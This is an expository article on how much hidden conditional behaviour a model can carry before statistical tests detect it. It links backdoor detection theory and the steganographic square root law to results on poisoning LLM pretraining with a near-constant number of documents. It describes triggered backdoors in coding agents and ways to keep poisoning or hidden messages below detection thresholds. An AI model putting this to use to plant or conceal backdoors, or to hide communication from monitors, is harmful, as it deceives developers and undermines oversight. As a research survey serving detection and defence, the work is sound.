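# How much hidden conditional behaviour can a model carry before it can be detected?

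## Hidden conditional behaviours and the four places to look for them

A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour in a machine learning model. The model acts normally unless a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. For example, a coding agent is a language model that writes commands and runs them on its user's computer. One with a backdoor may list files and search logs about as well as any other agent of its size, but often download and run a script from an attacker's server when a request contains a file path with the word "anthropic" in it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents like this to measure the risk in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and their capability tests on ordinary requests did not reveal the backdoors.

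The payload is what the model does once triggered, which here is running the attacker's script. The company name is a semantic trigger, meaning an ordinary topic, name or situation that also occurs in clean text. Other triggers are strings of odd characters that almost nobody would type. A trigger doesn't always produce the payload, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears.

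Data poisoning is one of the two main ways to put a backdoor into a model. An attacker slips documents into the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The attacker in the example needs only to do this, and has no access to the model, the training code or the later stages of training. The extent of the poisoning is measured by the number of poisoned documents k (the poison count), the total number of training documents n (the corpus size) and the poisoning rate k/n.

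Tampering directly with a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, takes a better-placed attacker, one who runs the training or can alter the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier scores well on the bank's test data, but the company knows how to change the last digits of a requested loan amount so that the classifier approves any application, and it can sell that knowledge to customers. This kind of attack can work even if nobody has tampered with the training data.

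How much hidden conditional behaviour a model can carry before a statistical test could reveal it depends first on what the tester can see.

### Four kinds of evidence

A developer can, in principle, inspect the training data. For a model trained on much of the public web, this means searching an enormous number of documents for a few odd ones. A customer who only rents access to the model sees its answers to test inputs, which is black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access and can see the weights as well. The fourth place to look is the live input and what the model is about to do in response, which can be seen only while the model is in use.

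Each place has a weakness. Test inputs are easy to run, but they can't expose a trigger that none of them contains, which is why the bank's spot checks fail in the example from Goldwasser and colleagues. The weights contain all of the model's behaviour but are hard to interpret. A live input that sets off the backdoor contains the trigger, so nobody has to search for it among all possible inputs, but the input has to be flagged before the payload does its damage. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats judging a model and judging a single input as separate problems.

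### Two hypotheses and two errors

In both problems the detector chooses between two hypotheses, clean or backdoored. Flagging something clean is a false alarm, and passing something backdoored is a miss. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything never misses. Yet Pichler and colleagues observe that the published results for almost all defences cover only backdoored models and omit the false alarm rate on clean ones.

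Suppose the thing under suspicion is a single document. Honest documents follow a clean distribution P0 and planted documents follow a poison distribution P1. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event A:

TV(P0, P1) = max over A of |P1(A) − P0(A)| = ½ Σ |P1(x) − P0(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. Now let A be the set of documents that some detector flags. Its false alarm rate is P0(A) and its miss rate is 1 − P1(A). The two add up to 1 − (P1(A) − P0(A)), and the difference in the bracket can't exceed the total variation distance. So for every detector

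false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P0, P1).

Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, proves that this also holds for detectors that make random choices, and that a detector attains the bound by flagging exactly those documents that are more probable under P1 than under P0. Canonne's lecture notes, *Learning and testing probability distributions*, describe the same result as a game. One player secretly tosses a fair coin to choose a distribution, draws a sample from it, and shows the sample to the other player. With the best strategy, the second player guesses the source correctly with probability ½ + TV/2, which is 55% at a distance of 0.1.

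Processing the evidence cannot increase the distance, a rule known as the data processing inequality. At least for data poisoning, this rule puts three of the four kinds of evidence in order, with the training data first, then the weights, then the answers. Training turns the data into weights, and running the model turns the weights into answers. Someone with the data, the training recipe and unlimited computing power could therefore carry out any test on the weights by training the model again, and someone with the weights could carry out any test on the answers. Pichler and colleagues use a similar ranking in their proofs, in which if detection fails for a tester who sees the training data, it also fails for one who sees only the trained model.

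The ranking is based on how much information each place contains and ignores the effort of finding it. A pattern that nobody would have picked out of billions of words of training data may well be easy to notice in the trained model. The ranking also doesn't apply when someone tampers with the weights directly, because the data may contain no trace of the behaviour and the weights are then the first place to find it.

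The live input falls outside the ranking because it introduces something new, the trigger. Total variation distance still applies there, and in one case operators already measure something close to it. Many systems speed up text generation by having a small draft model propose each next token (a word or piece of a word), which the main model then accepts or rejects. The expected acceptance rate equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses drops in this rate to detect triggers. If a trigger changes the main model's predictions but not the draft model's, the acceptance rate falls by at least the distance between the main model's normal and triggered predictions, minus twice the ordinary distance between the two models' predictions. This guarantee is worthless if the draft model imitates the main model poorly.

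### From one sample to many

The total variation distance for one document doesn't determine the distance for a thousand, so statisticians use two other measures.

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio between the distributions:

D(P1‖P0) = Σ P1(x) ln(P1(x)/P0(x))

The KL divergence for n independent samples is exactly n times the divergence D for one sample. Pinsker's inequality connects this to detector errors by capping the total variation distance at √(D/2) for one sample and √(nD/2) for n. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) lists both this cap and a second one, √(1 − e^(−nD)), which remains useful when n is large enough for Pinsker's cap to exceed 1.

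Chi-square divergence is the variance, under the clean distribution, of the ratio of poison to clean probability:

χ²(P1‖P0) = Σ (P1(x) − P0(x))² / P0(x)

The chi-square divergence is never smaller than the relative entropy, so a small chi-square divergence also guarantees a small total variation distance. It is useful mainly because it shrinks quickly as poisoned documents are diluted among clean ones. A random document from a poisoned corpus comes from the poisoned distribution P1 with probability k/n and from the clean distribution P0 otherwise. The chi-square divergence between this mixture and P0 is (k/n)² times the divergence between P1 and P0, so halving the poisoning rate cuts the divergence to a quarter. This squaring leads to the square root law, the rule that an imperfect hiding method can safely alter only about √n of n elements.

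### A coin that lands heads 51% of the time

Suppose someone records tosses of a fair coin, and a cheat replaces one toss in fifty, picked at random, with a head. Each recorded toss is then heads with probability 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.51. How many tosses does it take to detect the cheating?

For a single toss, the total variation distance is 0.01, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.99 and the test is nearly worthless. The relative entropy is 0.51 ln 1.02 + 0.49 ln 0.98, or about 0.0002, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance after n tosses is at most √n/100. After a hundred tosses it is at most 0.1, so no method of analysis can get the sum of the error rates below 0.9.

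The best test here counts heads and compares the total with a threshold halfway between the two expected totals. The table shows its performance, calculated with the normal approximation for the counts. The cap is the smaller of the two caps given above.

| Tosses | Expected extra heads | Standard deviation of the count | Cap on total variation distance | Actual distance | False alarms and misses, each |
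|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 46% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 16% |
| 27,000 | 270 | 82 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 5% |

So it takes about 27,000 tosses to bring both errors down to 5%. The second and third columns show why. The surplus of heads grows in proportion to n, but chance variation in the count grows only as √n. If ε is the bias (here 0.01), the surplus is εn and the chance variation is about √n/2. Their ratio is 2ε√n, so n has to grow as 1/ε² to keep the ratio constant as ε shrinks. A coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time would need four times as many tosses, about 108,000.

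No test can avoid this limit. *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) gives the general rule that a number of tosses proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² is necessary and sufficient to be right about a bias of ε with probability 1 − δ. So n tosses can reveal a bias down to about 1/√n, but not one much smaller. Kazemi and Jog (2026) give the same threshold for this task in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*.

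The inverse-square growth depends on heads being common. If one coin never lands heads and another does so 1% of the time, the total variation distance for one toss is again 0.01, but a single head identifies the second coin. Tossing that coin 299 times gives a 95% chance of seeing a head, and there are no false alarms. The required number of tosses here grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is now the second coin's chance of heads. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses this pair to show that the number also depends on which coin is less likely before any tosses, with an extra logarithmic factor when it is the coin that never lands heads. The difficulty of detecting a backdoor depends heavily on which case it resembles. A planted string that never occurs in honest text is like a head from a coin that should never land heads, while a planted document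 about an ordinary company is more like one extra head among thousands.

### Is anything hidden, where is it, and what does it do?

These three questions can have very different answers, though people tend to conflate them under the word "detection". From the record of 27,000 tosses, a tester can be fairly sure that someone has cheated. About 540 of the roughly 13,770 heads are planted, but all the heads look exactly alike, so the chance that any particular one is planted is about 4%. More tosses make the tester surer of the cheating but don't change that 4%. Similarly, a developer could have good evidence that a corpus contains poison and still have no idea which documents to remove.

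A strange string that recurs in the training data may also reveal where a backdoor is before anyone knows its payload. A monitor that stops an agent from running a script from an unknown server blocks the payload even if the trigger remains unknown.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) scores flagging a backdoor separately from describing it. A language model reviews a one-page summary of an update, which is the change that further training made to another model's weights. Under criteria fixed in advance, the reviewer had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored updates and at most 9 of 320 clean ones, few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is under 5%. To count as describing the backdoors too, it had to describe the backdoor correctly for at least 34 of the 47 backdoored updates.

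### Two meanings of "undetectable"

So far we have assumed a detector with unlimited computing power. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even such a detector can't do much better than guessing, meaning that the total variation distance between clean and backdoored evidence is close to zero. It is computationally undetectable if no detector that runs in feasible time can do much better than guessing. This second condition is weaker, because it can hold even when the two distributions hardly overlap, as long as finding the difference would take infeasibly long.

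Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors in machine learning, and their definitions are computational. In one of their constructions, the trigger is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. A tester with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible input, but a real tester with black-box access has no feasible way to find one. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a tester with the weights can check everything that a tester with only the answers can check, and more, so any claim of undetectability has to specify the type of access.

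*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a backdoor can be statistically undetectable even to a tester who holds every weight, for a restricted class of networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them in feasible time. The dishonest trainer can find them by picking a secret first and generating the random layer around it. The resulting weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones, so the main difference is that the trainer knows the secret.

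That proof needs an exact description of how honest weights are distributed. The white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues need one too. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that those results cover single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down that distribution for a large language model, so a tester who wants to compare a suspect model with P0 must first estimate P0.

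## How much can be hidden in a message before it shows

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, and it has a well-developed theory of how much someone can alter before a test detects the change. An attacker who adds a few documents to a corpus has much the same problem as someone who hides a message in a photograph by altering a few pixels. Both have to make changes without shifting the overall statistics enough for anyone to notice.

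The standard setting is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons proposed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but inspects every one, and will cut off contact at the first sign of a hidden plan. Encryption alone doesn't help, because a page of ciphertext is itself suspicious. Alice has to send something the warden would expect to see. Steganographers call such an innocent object a cover, and today it is usually a digital image. They also assume that the warden knows Alice's whole method and lacks only a secret key that she and Bob agreed on before their arrest.

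The warden only needs to know that the cover contains a hidden message, not what it says or where it is.

### Security as relative entropy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P0 be the distribution of what Alice sends when she is hiding nothing, and P1 the distribution when she is hiding something. A system is ε-secure if the relative entropy D(P0‖P1) is at most ε. (Cachin puts the innocent distribution first. When the two distributions are close, both orders give nearly the same value.)

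The data processing inequality holds for relative entropy too, so this number limits any verdict that the warden can reach. Let a be the false alarm rate and b the miss rate. The verdict is "guilty" with probability a for an innocent message and 1 − b for an altered one, and the relative entropy between these two verdict distributions can't exceed ε:

a ln(a/(1 − b)) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/b) ≤ ε

A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner has a = 0, and the inequality reduces to b ≥ e^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, this warden misses at least 90% of hidden messages. A warden who accepts a 5% false alarm rate still misses at least about 79%. With ε = 0, which Cachin calls perfect security, the two distributions are identical and the warden can only guess.

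Relative entropy adds up across messages, so a system that is fairly safe for one message may not be safe for many. If each message contributes 0.1, the total after fifty messages is 5, and the guaranteed minimum miss rate for a warden who makes no false accusations falls from 90% to 0.7%. The square root law concerns this total, but Cachin's definition for repeated messages divides it by the number of messages, so a system can count as ε-secure even as the warden becomes practically certain that something is hidden.

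The model also depends entirely on having the right P0, the distribution of innocent messages. Suppose Alice and Bob normally exchange random bits. Then Alice can encrypt her message with a one-time pad, which combines it with a secret random string, and the result is perfectly secure because it is also a string of random bits. The proof is correct, but its assumption about what innocent prisoners send is absurd because, as Cachin points out, no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

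### Perfect and imperfect systems

Alice can send long messages with perfect security if she knows the cover distribution exactly. She can build an ideal compression program for covers, which turns typical covers into random-looking bits, and run it backwards. She encrypts her message so that it looks like random bits and feeds it to the decompressor, which outputs an ordinary cover. Bob compresses the cover to recover the bits. Filler (2011) notes in *Imperfect Stegosystems* that the maximum message length in a perfect system is the entropy of the cover, which for most sources grows in proportion to the cover's size n. A cover made of a million independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.6, has an entropy of about 971,000 bits.

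A sender who can't describe the distribution but has an endless supply of covers can use another method. Alice and Bob agree on a secret function that turns any photograph into a single bit, and Alice keeps taking photographs until one gives the next bit of her message. This takes about two photographs per bit, so the amount she can send is again proportional to the number of photographs. Putting more bits in each photograph quickly becomes impractical, since getting 20 chosen bits would take about a million attempts. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, describes both approaches but notes that nobody can tell whether a real system is perfect. For example, successive photographs depend on one another, and Alice's selection could disturb that dependence.

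In practice, almost everyone hides a message by slightly changing a genuine image. The simplest method overwrites the lowest binary digit of some pixels with message bits, so a grey level of 100 may become 101, a change nobody can see. Filler works out that this method would be perfect, meaning that the relative entropy between innocent and altered images would be zero, only if the original pixels were independent of one another and the two grey levels in each pair (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) were equally common. Photographs don't meet these conditions, so the relative entropy is above zero, though it may be small.

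The amount a slightly imperfect system can safely hide is not proportional to n, as it is for a perfect system.

### The square root law for independent bits

In 1996, the security researcher Ross Anderson suspected that the more material the warden sees, the smaller the share of it Alice can safely alter, because the warden can estimate its statistics better. Ker conjectured a square root relationship in 2005 and first proved one in 2006.

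In the simplest version of the theorem, the cover is n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. Alice replaces each bit with probability m/n, so she replaces about m in all, and a replaced bit is 1 with probability q, which differs from p. The number m corresponds to the poison count k in a corpus. The cheat who replaced one coin toss in fifty with a head is a special case, with p = ½ and q = 1. If m/√n grows without limit as n grows, there is a detector whose false-alarm and miss rates both go to zero. If m/√n shrinks to zero, every detector's performance approaches that of random guessing.

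For the first half, counting ones is enough, as it was with the coin. Suppose q is larger than p (if not, count zeros). An innocent cover contains pn ones on average, and an altered one contains pn + m(q − p). The detector sets its threshold halfway between, so it makes a mistake only if the count strays from its average by at least m(q − p)/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sum of independent bits strays from its average, then gives

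false alarm rate and miss rate, each ≤ exp(−m²(q − p)²/(2n)).

Both go to zero as m²/n goes to infinity, which is the same as m/√n going to infinity.

The second half has to cover every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented, and this is where relative entropy comes in. A bit of an altered message is 1 with probability p + (m/n)(q − p). Its chi-square divergence from an innocent bit is (m/n)²(q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which caps the relative entropy per bit, so for the whole message

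total relative entropy ≤ m²(q − p)²/(n p(1 − p)).

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half of this, which is a constant times m/√n. As m/√n goes to zero, so do the distance and every detector's advantage over guessing.

The ratio m/n is squared because replacing a few bits doesn't change the relative entropy to first order. The replacements take from zeros whatever probability they add to ones, and the two effects cancel. The remaining relative entropy is of order (m/n)² per bit, or m²/n over n bits. Filler's series expansion shows that when m/n is small, the true relative entropy is about half the bound above.

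If m is a fixed multiple of √n, the errors settle between zero and chance, at a level that depends on the multiple.

### A cover of a million bits

Suppose n is one million and each bit of the cover is 1 with probability 0.6. Alice's encrypted message looks like fair coin tosses, so q = 0.5, and each replaced bit can carry one bit of message. An innocent cover has 600,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 490. Replacing ten bits lowers the expected number of ones by one. The table shows how well the counting detector does, again using the normal approximation.

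| Replaced bits m | m/√n | Missing ones, on average | In standard deviations | False alarms and misses, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 16,000 | 16 | 1,600 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 6.1 | 0.1% |

At 1,000 replaced bits, the total relative entropy is about 0.02, so by Pinsker's inequality no method of analysis can bring the sum of the two error rates below 0.9. Counting gives a sum of 0.92, so a better detector could lower it by at most about 0.02.

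A sender with a perfect system could have put 971,000 bits into this cover, while the imperfect system reaches 5% errors at about 16,000 bits. The gap widens as covers get larger. In a cover of four million bits, Alice could replace 32,000 at the same risk, which is twice as many bits but half the share of the cover.

The safe number of replacements grows in proportion to √n, but it can be smaller than √n, because the constant depends on how much the replacements differ from what they replace. With p = ½ and q = 1, as with the cheat's coin, 1,000 replacements in a million would already push both errors down to 31%.

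### Fisher information and dependent covers

That constant comes from the Fisher information I, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to the first few changes. The total relative entropy after m changes is approximately

½ · n · (m/n)² · I,

so a sender who wants to keep it below ε can make about √(2εn/I) changes. For independent bits, I is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), or about 0.042 in the example. If Alice's replaced bits were 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, I would fall to a quarter of that and she could make twice as many changes.

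Filler defines the root rate, the number of message bits per square root of the cover size, as a fairer way to compare hiding methods than bits per pixel. In Filler's model of photographs, randomly adding or subtracting one from a pixel is close to the best possible among methods that change each pixel by at most one. It beats overwriting the lowest bit, which can only raise even grey levels and lower odd ones, leaving an asymmetry that detectors can find.

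In real covers, elements depend on each other, and neighbouring pixels are especially alike. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for covers that form a Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before it. Filler's later account of the proof assumes that every transition between values has some positive probability, and that Alice changes each element independently of the others. If Alice's method is imperfect, it changes the frequency of at least one pair of neighbouring values. The detector counts how often that pair occurs and compares this with the expected frequency. Dependence in a Markov chain falls exponentially with distance, so elements far apart are almost independent, and chance variation in the count still grows only as √n.

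The dependence gives the warden more to check. A hiding method could preserve the frequency of every grey level and still disturb the pairs, and one that preserved the pairs would probably disturb longer patterns. The square root law holds for every system in this class of covers and changes unless the Fisher information I is exactly zero. Filler proves that such a system is perfectly secure, meaning the hidden message is undetectable, and the safe amount is then proportional to n again.

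### Why some versions have an extra log n

The law limits the number of changes Alice can make, but a change can carry more than one bit of the message because she can also choose where to make it.

Alice can send Bob any three-bit message in a block of seven bits by flipping at most one of them. The positions are numbered from 1 to 7 in binary, as 001 to 111. Bob reads the message by taking the exclusive-or of the numbers of all positions that contain a 1, which means that each digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of those numbers have a 1 in that place. For example, if only positions 3 and 5 contain ones, Bob combines 011 and 101 to get 110. If Alice wants him to read 100, she needs to change the middle digit, so she flips position 2, which is 010. In general, a block of 2^r − 1 bits can carry r message bits with at most one flip.

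A million-bit cover contains 977 blocks of 1,023 bits, and each block carries ten message bits with at most one flip. Alice can therefore send about 9,800 bits with at most 977 flips. As the cover length n grows, she can use about √n blocks of length √n, each carrying about ½ log₂ n bits with at most one flip. The message length then grows as √n log n, while the number of flips grows only as √n. Filler shows that no coding scheme can improve on this order of growth, because this scheme already uses essentially all the information in the choice of which bits to flip.

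The log factor therefore applies to the length of the message, not to the amount of disturbance the warden can measure. It matters to someone hiding a message, but the number of elements in a collection that can differ before a test detects it is still of order √n.

### The law needs a long secret key

In the proof, the warden doesn't know which bits Alice has replaced. Bob has to know, or he couldn't read the message, so he and Alice must share a secret that identifies the positions. Ker calculates that this secret would be about m log₂ n bits long if Alice could choose any m of the n positions, in any order. For 1,000 positions in a million, that is nearly 20,000 bits, twenty times the length of the message. If the prisoners could secretly share that much information beforehand, they could have shared the escape plan the same way.

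A shorter key is enough, but Ker proved in 2009 that its length must be at least proportional to the message length for the square root law to hold. The danger with a short key is that a warden with unlimited computing power can try every possible key.

Suppose Alice replaces 1,000 bits of the million-bit cover but uses a ten-bit key, so that there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions. For each set, the warden calculates a log-likelihood ratio measuring how much better the bits there fit a fair coin than the usual 60% of ones, and keeps the highest. The true set's ratio averages about 20, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A wrong set reaches 10 with probability at most e^(−10), so probably none of the wrong sets does. With a threshold near 10, both error rates are about 5% or lower, compared with 46% from counting ones over the whole cover.

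A data poisoner doesn't have to meet this requirement, because the model is trained on every document and no recipient needs to be told which ones are planted.

### Tests on photographs

The theorems apply to the best possible detector and a cover source that can be specified exactly. Neither exists for photographs, so whether the law holds for real images has to be tested by experiment.

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods, some working on raw pixels and some on the coefficients that JPEG files store instead. They varied image and message sizes, measured detectability with four detection methods, and found close agreement with a square root law. In one of the JPEG experiments, reprinted by Filler, they searched at each image size for the longest message that left the detector with a fixed average error. The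 length of that message grew as n^0.532 for an error of 10% and as n^0.535 for an error of 25%, where n is the number of non-zero coefficients available for hiding. An image with four times as many of these coefficients could therefore hold about 2.1 times as much, compared with 2 times under the square root law and 4 times if capacity were proportional to n.

Later hiding methods are adaptive. They score each coefficient by how noticeable a change to it would be, and concentrate the changes where they are hardest to notice, such as in foliage or gravel rather than a clear sky. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) repeated the JPEG experiments with an adaptive method called J-UNIWARD and a detector that used 22,510 features of each image, against 274 in the earlier study. The first of its two collections had 9,539 photographs that one person took with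 one camera, and the second had 10,000 from several cameras. Vlasov cropped each photograph to ten sizes in the first collection and eight in the second, and made the messages grow with the number of pixels N in four different ways. All four rules gave the same message length at a middle size. In the first collection, that length was 70,252 bits in an image of 2048 × 1536 pixels, or about one bit for every 45 pixels.

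As images got larger, messages of constant length became harder to detect and messages with length proportional to N became easier. Detectability stayed roughly level when message length was proportional to √N or √N log N. In both collections, it changed less with image size for √N log N, as expected for a method that encodes information in the choice of positions.

The evidence for the log factor is weaker than the evidence for the square root. Excluding the smallest size, which Vlasov treated as an outlier, the images in the first collection ranged from under a million pixels to about seven million. Over that range √N nearly triples, while log N grows by only about 16%. Each result also came from a single split of the images into training and test sets. With data like this, it is easy to rule out constant and proportional growth but much harder to tell √N from √N log N.

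Simply counting elements is also misleading for adaptive methods, which choose the best places to hide data. If the middle of a photograph is a face and the edges are sky, the full image has more pixels than a central crop, but not proportionally more good hiding places. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* studies this problem with a detector that takes the hider's choices into account. It first tested Ker's generalisation of the square root law to adaptive hiding, which didn't seem tight enough at realistic image sizes. Real images did show the expected growth once the experimenters cropped them so that small and large versions had the same mix of good and bad hiding places. So n has to count comparable elements, because doubling a collection by adding material in which nobody could hide anything doesn't make the hiding any safer.

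### Covert radio

The same law applies to radio communication, where Alice wants to transmit to Bob without the warden noticing that she is transmitting. She hides her signal in noise instead of in a photograph. Boulat Bash and colleagues proved that in n uses of a channel with Gaussian noise, she can reliably send on the order of √n bits, and no more, if the warden is to do little better than guess.

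*Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) shows that the mathematics is nearly identical. Alice is silent most of the time and sends an active symbol with a small probability α. Each symbol the warden receives therefore comes from a mixture of two distributions, one for silence and one for the active symbol, like a random document from a poisoned corpus. For small α, the relative entropy between this mixture and pure silence is about α²/2 times the chi-square divergence between the two distributions. Over n symbols, the total relative entropy is n times larger, and it goes to zero as long as the number of active symbols is small compared with √n.

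The radio version usually has no log factor because the channel is noisy. In the seven-bit example, Bob could read the positions because he received exactly the bits that Alice sent. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, attribute the extra log n in some steganographic models to this assumption of a noiseless channel. Bloch identifies an exception that supports the explanation. If an active symbol sometimes produces a reading at Bob's end that silence never produces, Bob can be certain where some of the symbols are, and Alice can again send √n log n bits. But if the warden can get such a reading, Alice can't safely send anything, because a single one proves that she is transmitting.

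The scheme of Bash and colleagues needed a secret key of order √n log n bits, longer than the message. Bloch reduced the key to order √n bits and showed that none is needed when Bob's channel is better than the warden's, because the warden's extra noise can replace the shared secret. Che and colleagues also proved that no key is needed for channels that flip bits at random, provided that the warden's channel flips more bits than Bob's.

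For Gaussian noise the constant is also known. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, consider a faint signal underneath a public broadcast, with a warden who knows everything obtainable about the broadcast and subtracts it as well as possible. The longest covert message is approximately

(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) · √(δn) bits,

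where δ is the allowed relative entropy, σ_B² is the variance of Bob's noise, and σ₀² is the variance of whatever the warden has left after the subtraction. If the two variances are equal and δ is 0.01, a million uses of the channel carry about 144 bits, and the warden's error rates add up to at least 0.93. The broadcast gives Alice no cover except for the part that the warden fails to predict. The formula requires the warden to know σ₀² exactly, and Che and colleagues prove for their own channels that when the noise level is sufficiently uncertain, Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to n.

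## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, set against the square root limit

The same mathematics applies to a training corpus, with documents in place of pixels or bits. An attacker has planted k of the n documents, and a developer who can read all n wants to know whether any are planted. The square root law limits how many the attacker can plant before some test of the whole corpus would detect them, but only training experiments can show how many a backdoor needs.

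### The limit for a corpus

Suppose documents are independent draws, from P0 in an honest corpus and from a mixture M in a poisoned one, where P1 has weight k/n and P0 has the rest. The mixture differs from P0 by a small multiple of the difference between P1 and P0:

M(x) − P0(x) = (k/n) · (P1(x) − P0(x))

Squaring both sides, dividing by P0(x) and summing over all possible documents x gives the chi-square divergence of the mixture, which is (k/n)² · χ²(P1‖P0). This caps the relative entropy per document, so for the whole corpus

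total relative entropy ≤ n · (k/n)² · χ²(P1‖P0) = (k²/n) · χ²(P1‖P0).

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on errors:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − k · √(χ²(P1‖P0) / (2n)).

So every test does badly when k is far below √(n/χ²). If k is a seventh of that, no test can get the sum of its error rates much below 0.9.

If the planted documents look just like honest documents on a topic that takes up a fraction f of clean text, the chi-square divergence χ² is 1/f − 1. For a topic that accounts for one document in 10,000, in a corpus of 260 million documents, the divergence is about 10,000 and √(n/χ²) is about 160. An honest corpus would have about 26,000 documents on the topic, with a standard deviation of about 160, so 250 planted ones would raise the count by about one and a half standard deviations. A developer who knew which topic to count could get each error rate down to about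 22%.

The bound covers tests that score documents one at a time as well as tests of overall statistics, and it holds even if the developer knows P0 exactly. It also holds if the attacker plants exactly k documents at random positions, instead of k on average. However, it assumes that documents are independent, which is doubtful because web pages copy one another and cluster by site. Copying among honest documents helps the attacker by making the count of any feature vary more, while copying among planted documents helps the developer, because a cluster of near-identical pages can be conspicuous even if each page would pass on its own.

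### When one document gives the poisoning away

The chi-square divergence has P0(x) in the denominator, so it is infinite if the planted documents contain something that clean text never contains. In that case the bound doesn't guarantee that the attacker can hide even one document. A developer who knows what to look for can detect the poisoning from a single document with no false alarms, as with the coin that should never land heads.

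A rare item is nearly as bad for the attacker as one that never appears in clean documents. Suppose one clean document in 100 million contains a certain string. The string would turn up two or three times in 260 million clean documents, so 250 planted copies would be obvious to anyone who counted it. In the formula, χ² is about 100 million and √(n/χ²) falls to 1.6 documents.

However, the developer has to know which string to count. Nearly every long document contains a phrase that occurs nowhere else, so novelty alone is weak evidence of poisoning. This is the main difficulty for tests that score single documents.

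### Earlier studies counted in percentages

Until recently, researchers who poisoned the pretraining of language models (the first and longest stage of training, mostly on web text) assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1% in 2024 and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training corpus.

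In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment as one of ten in a single training run. They used 235 million poisoned tokens out of 210 billion, again about 0.1%, and the model learned to repeat its prompt when it saw the trigger. This confirmed that 0.1% is enough but did not show that an attacker needs that much.

The difference matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would have to supply 260 million tokens, or 260,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that number would grow with every new generation of models.

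### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead kept the number of planted documents fixed as the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that many tokens, giving eight combinations of model and corpus, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and trained each setup with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

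Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions.

They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a sequence of tokens each picked at random from 50 equally likely options. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

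With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The threshold for this payload is therefore between 100 and 250 documents, and the experiment can't narrow it further.

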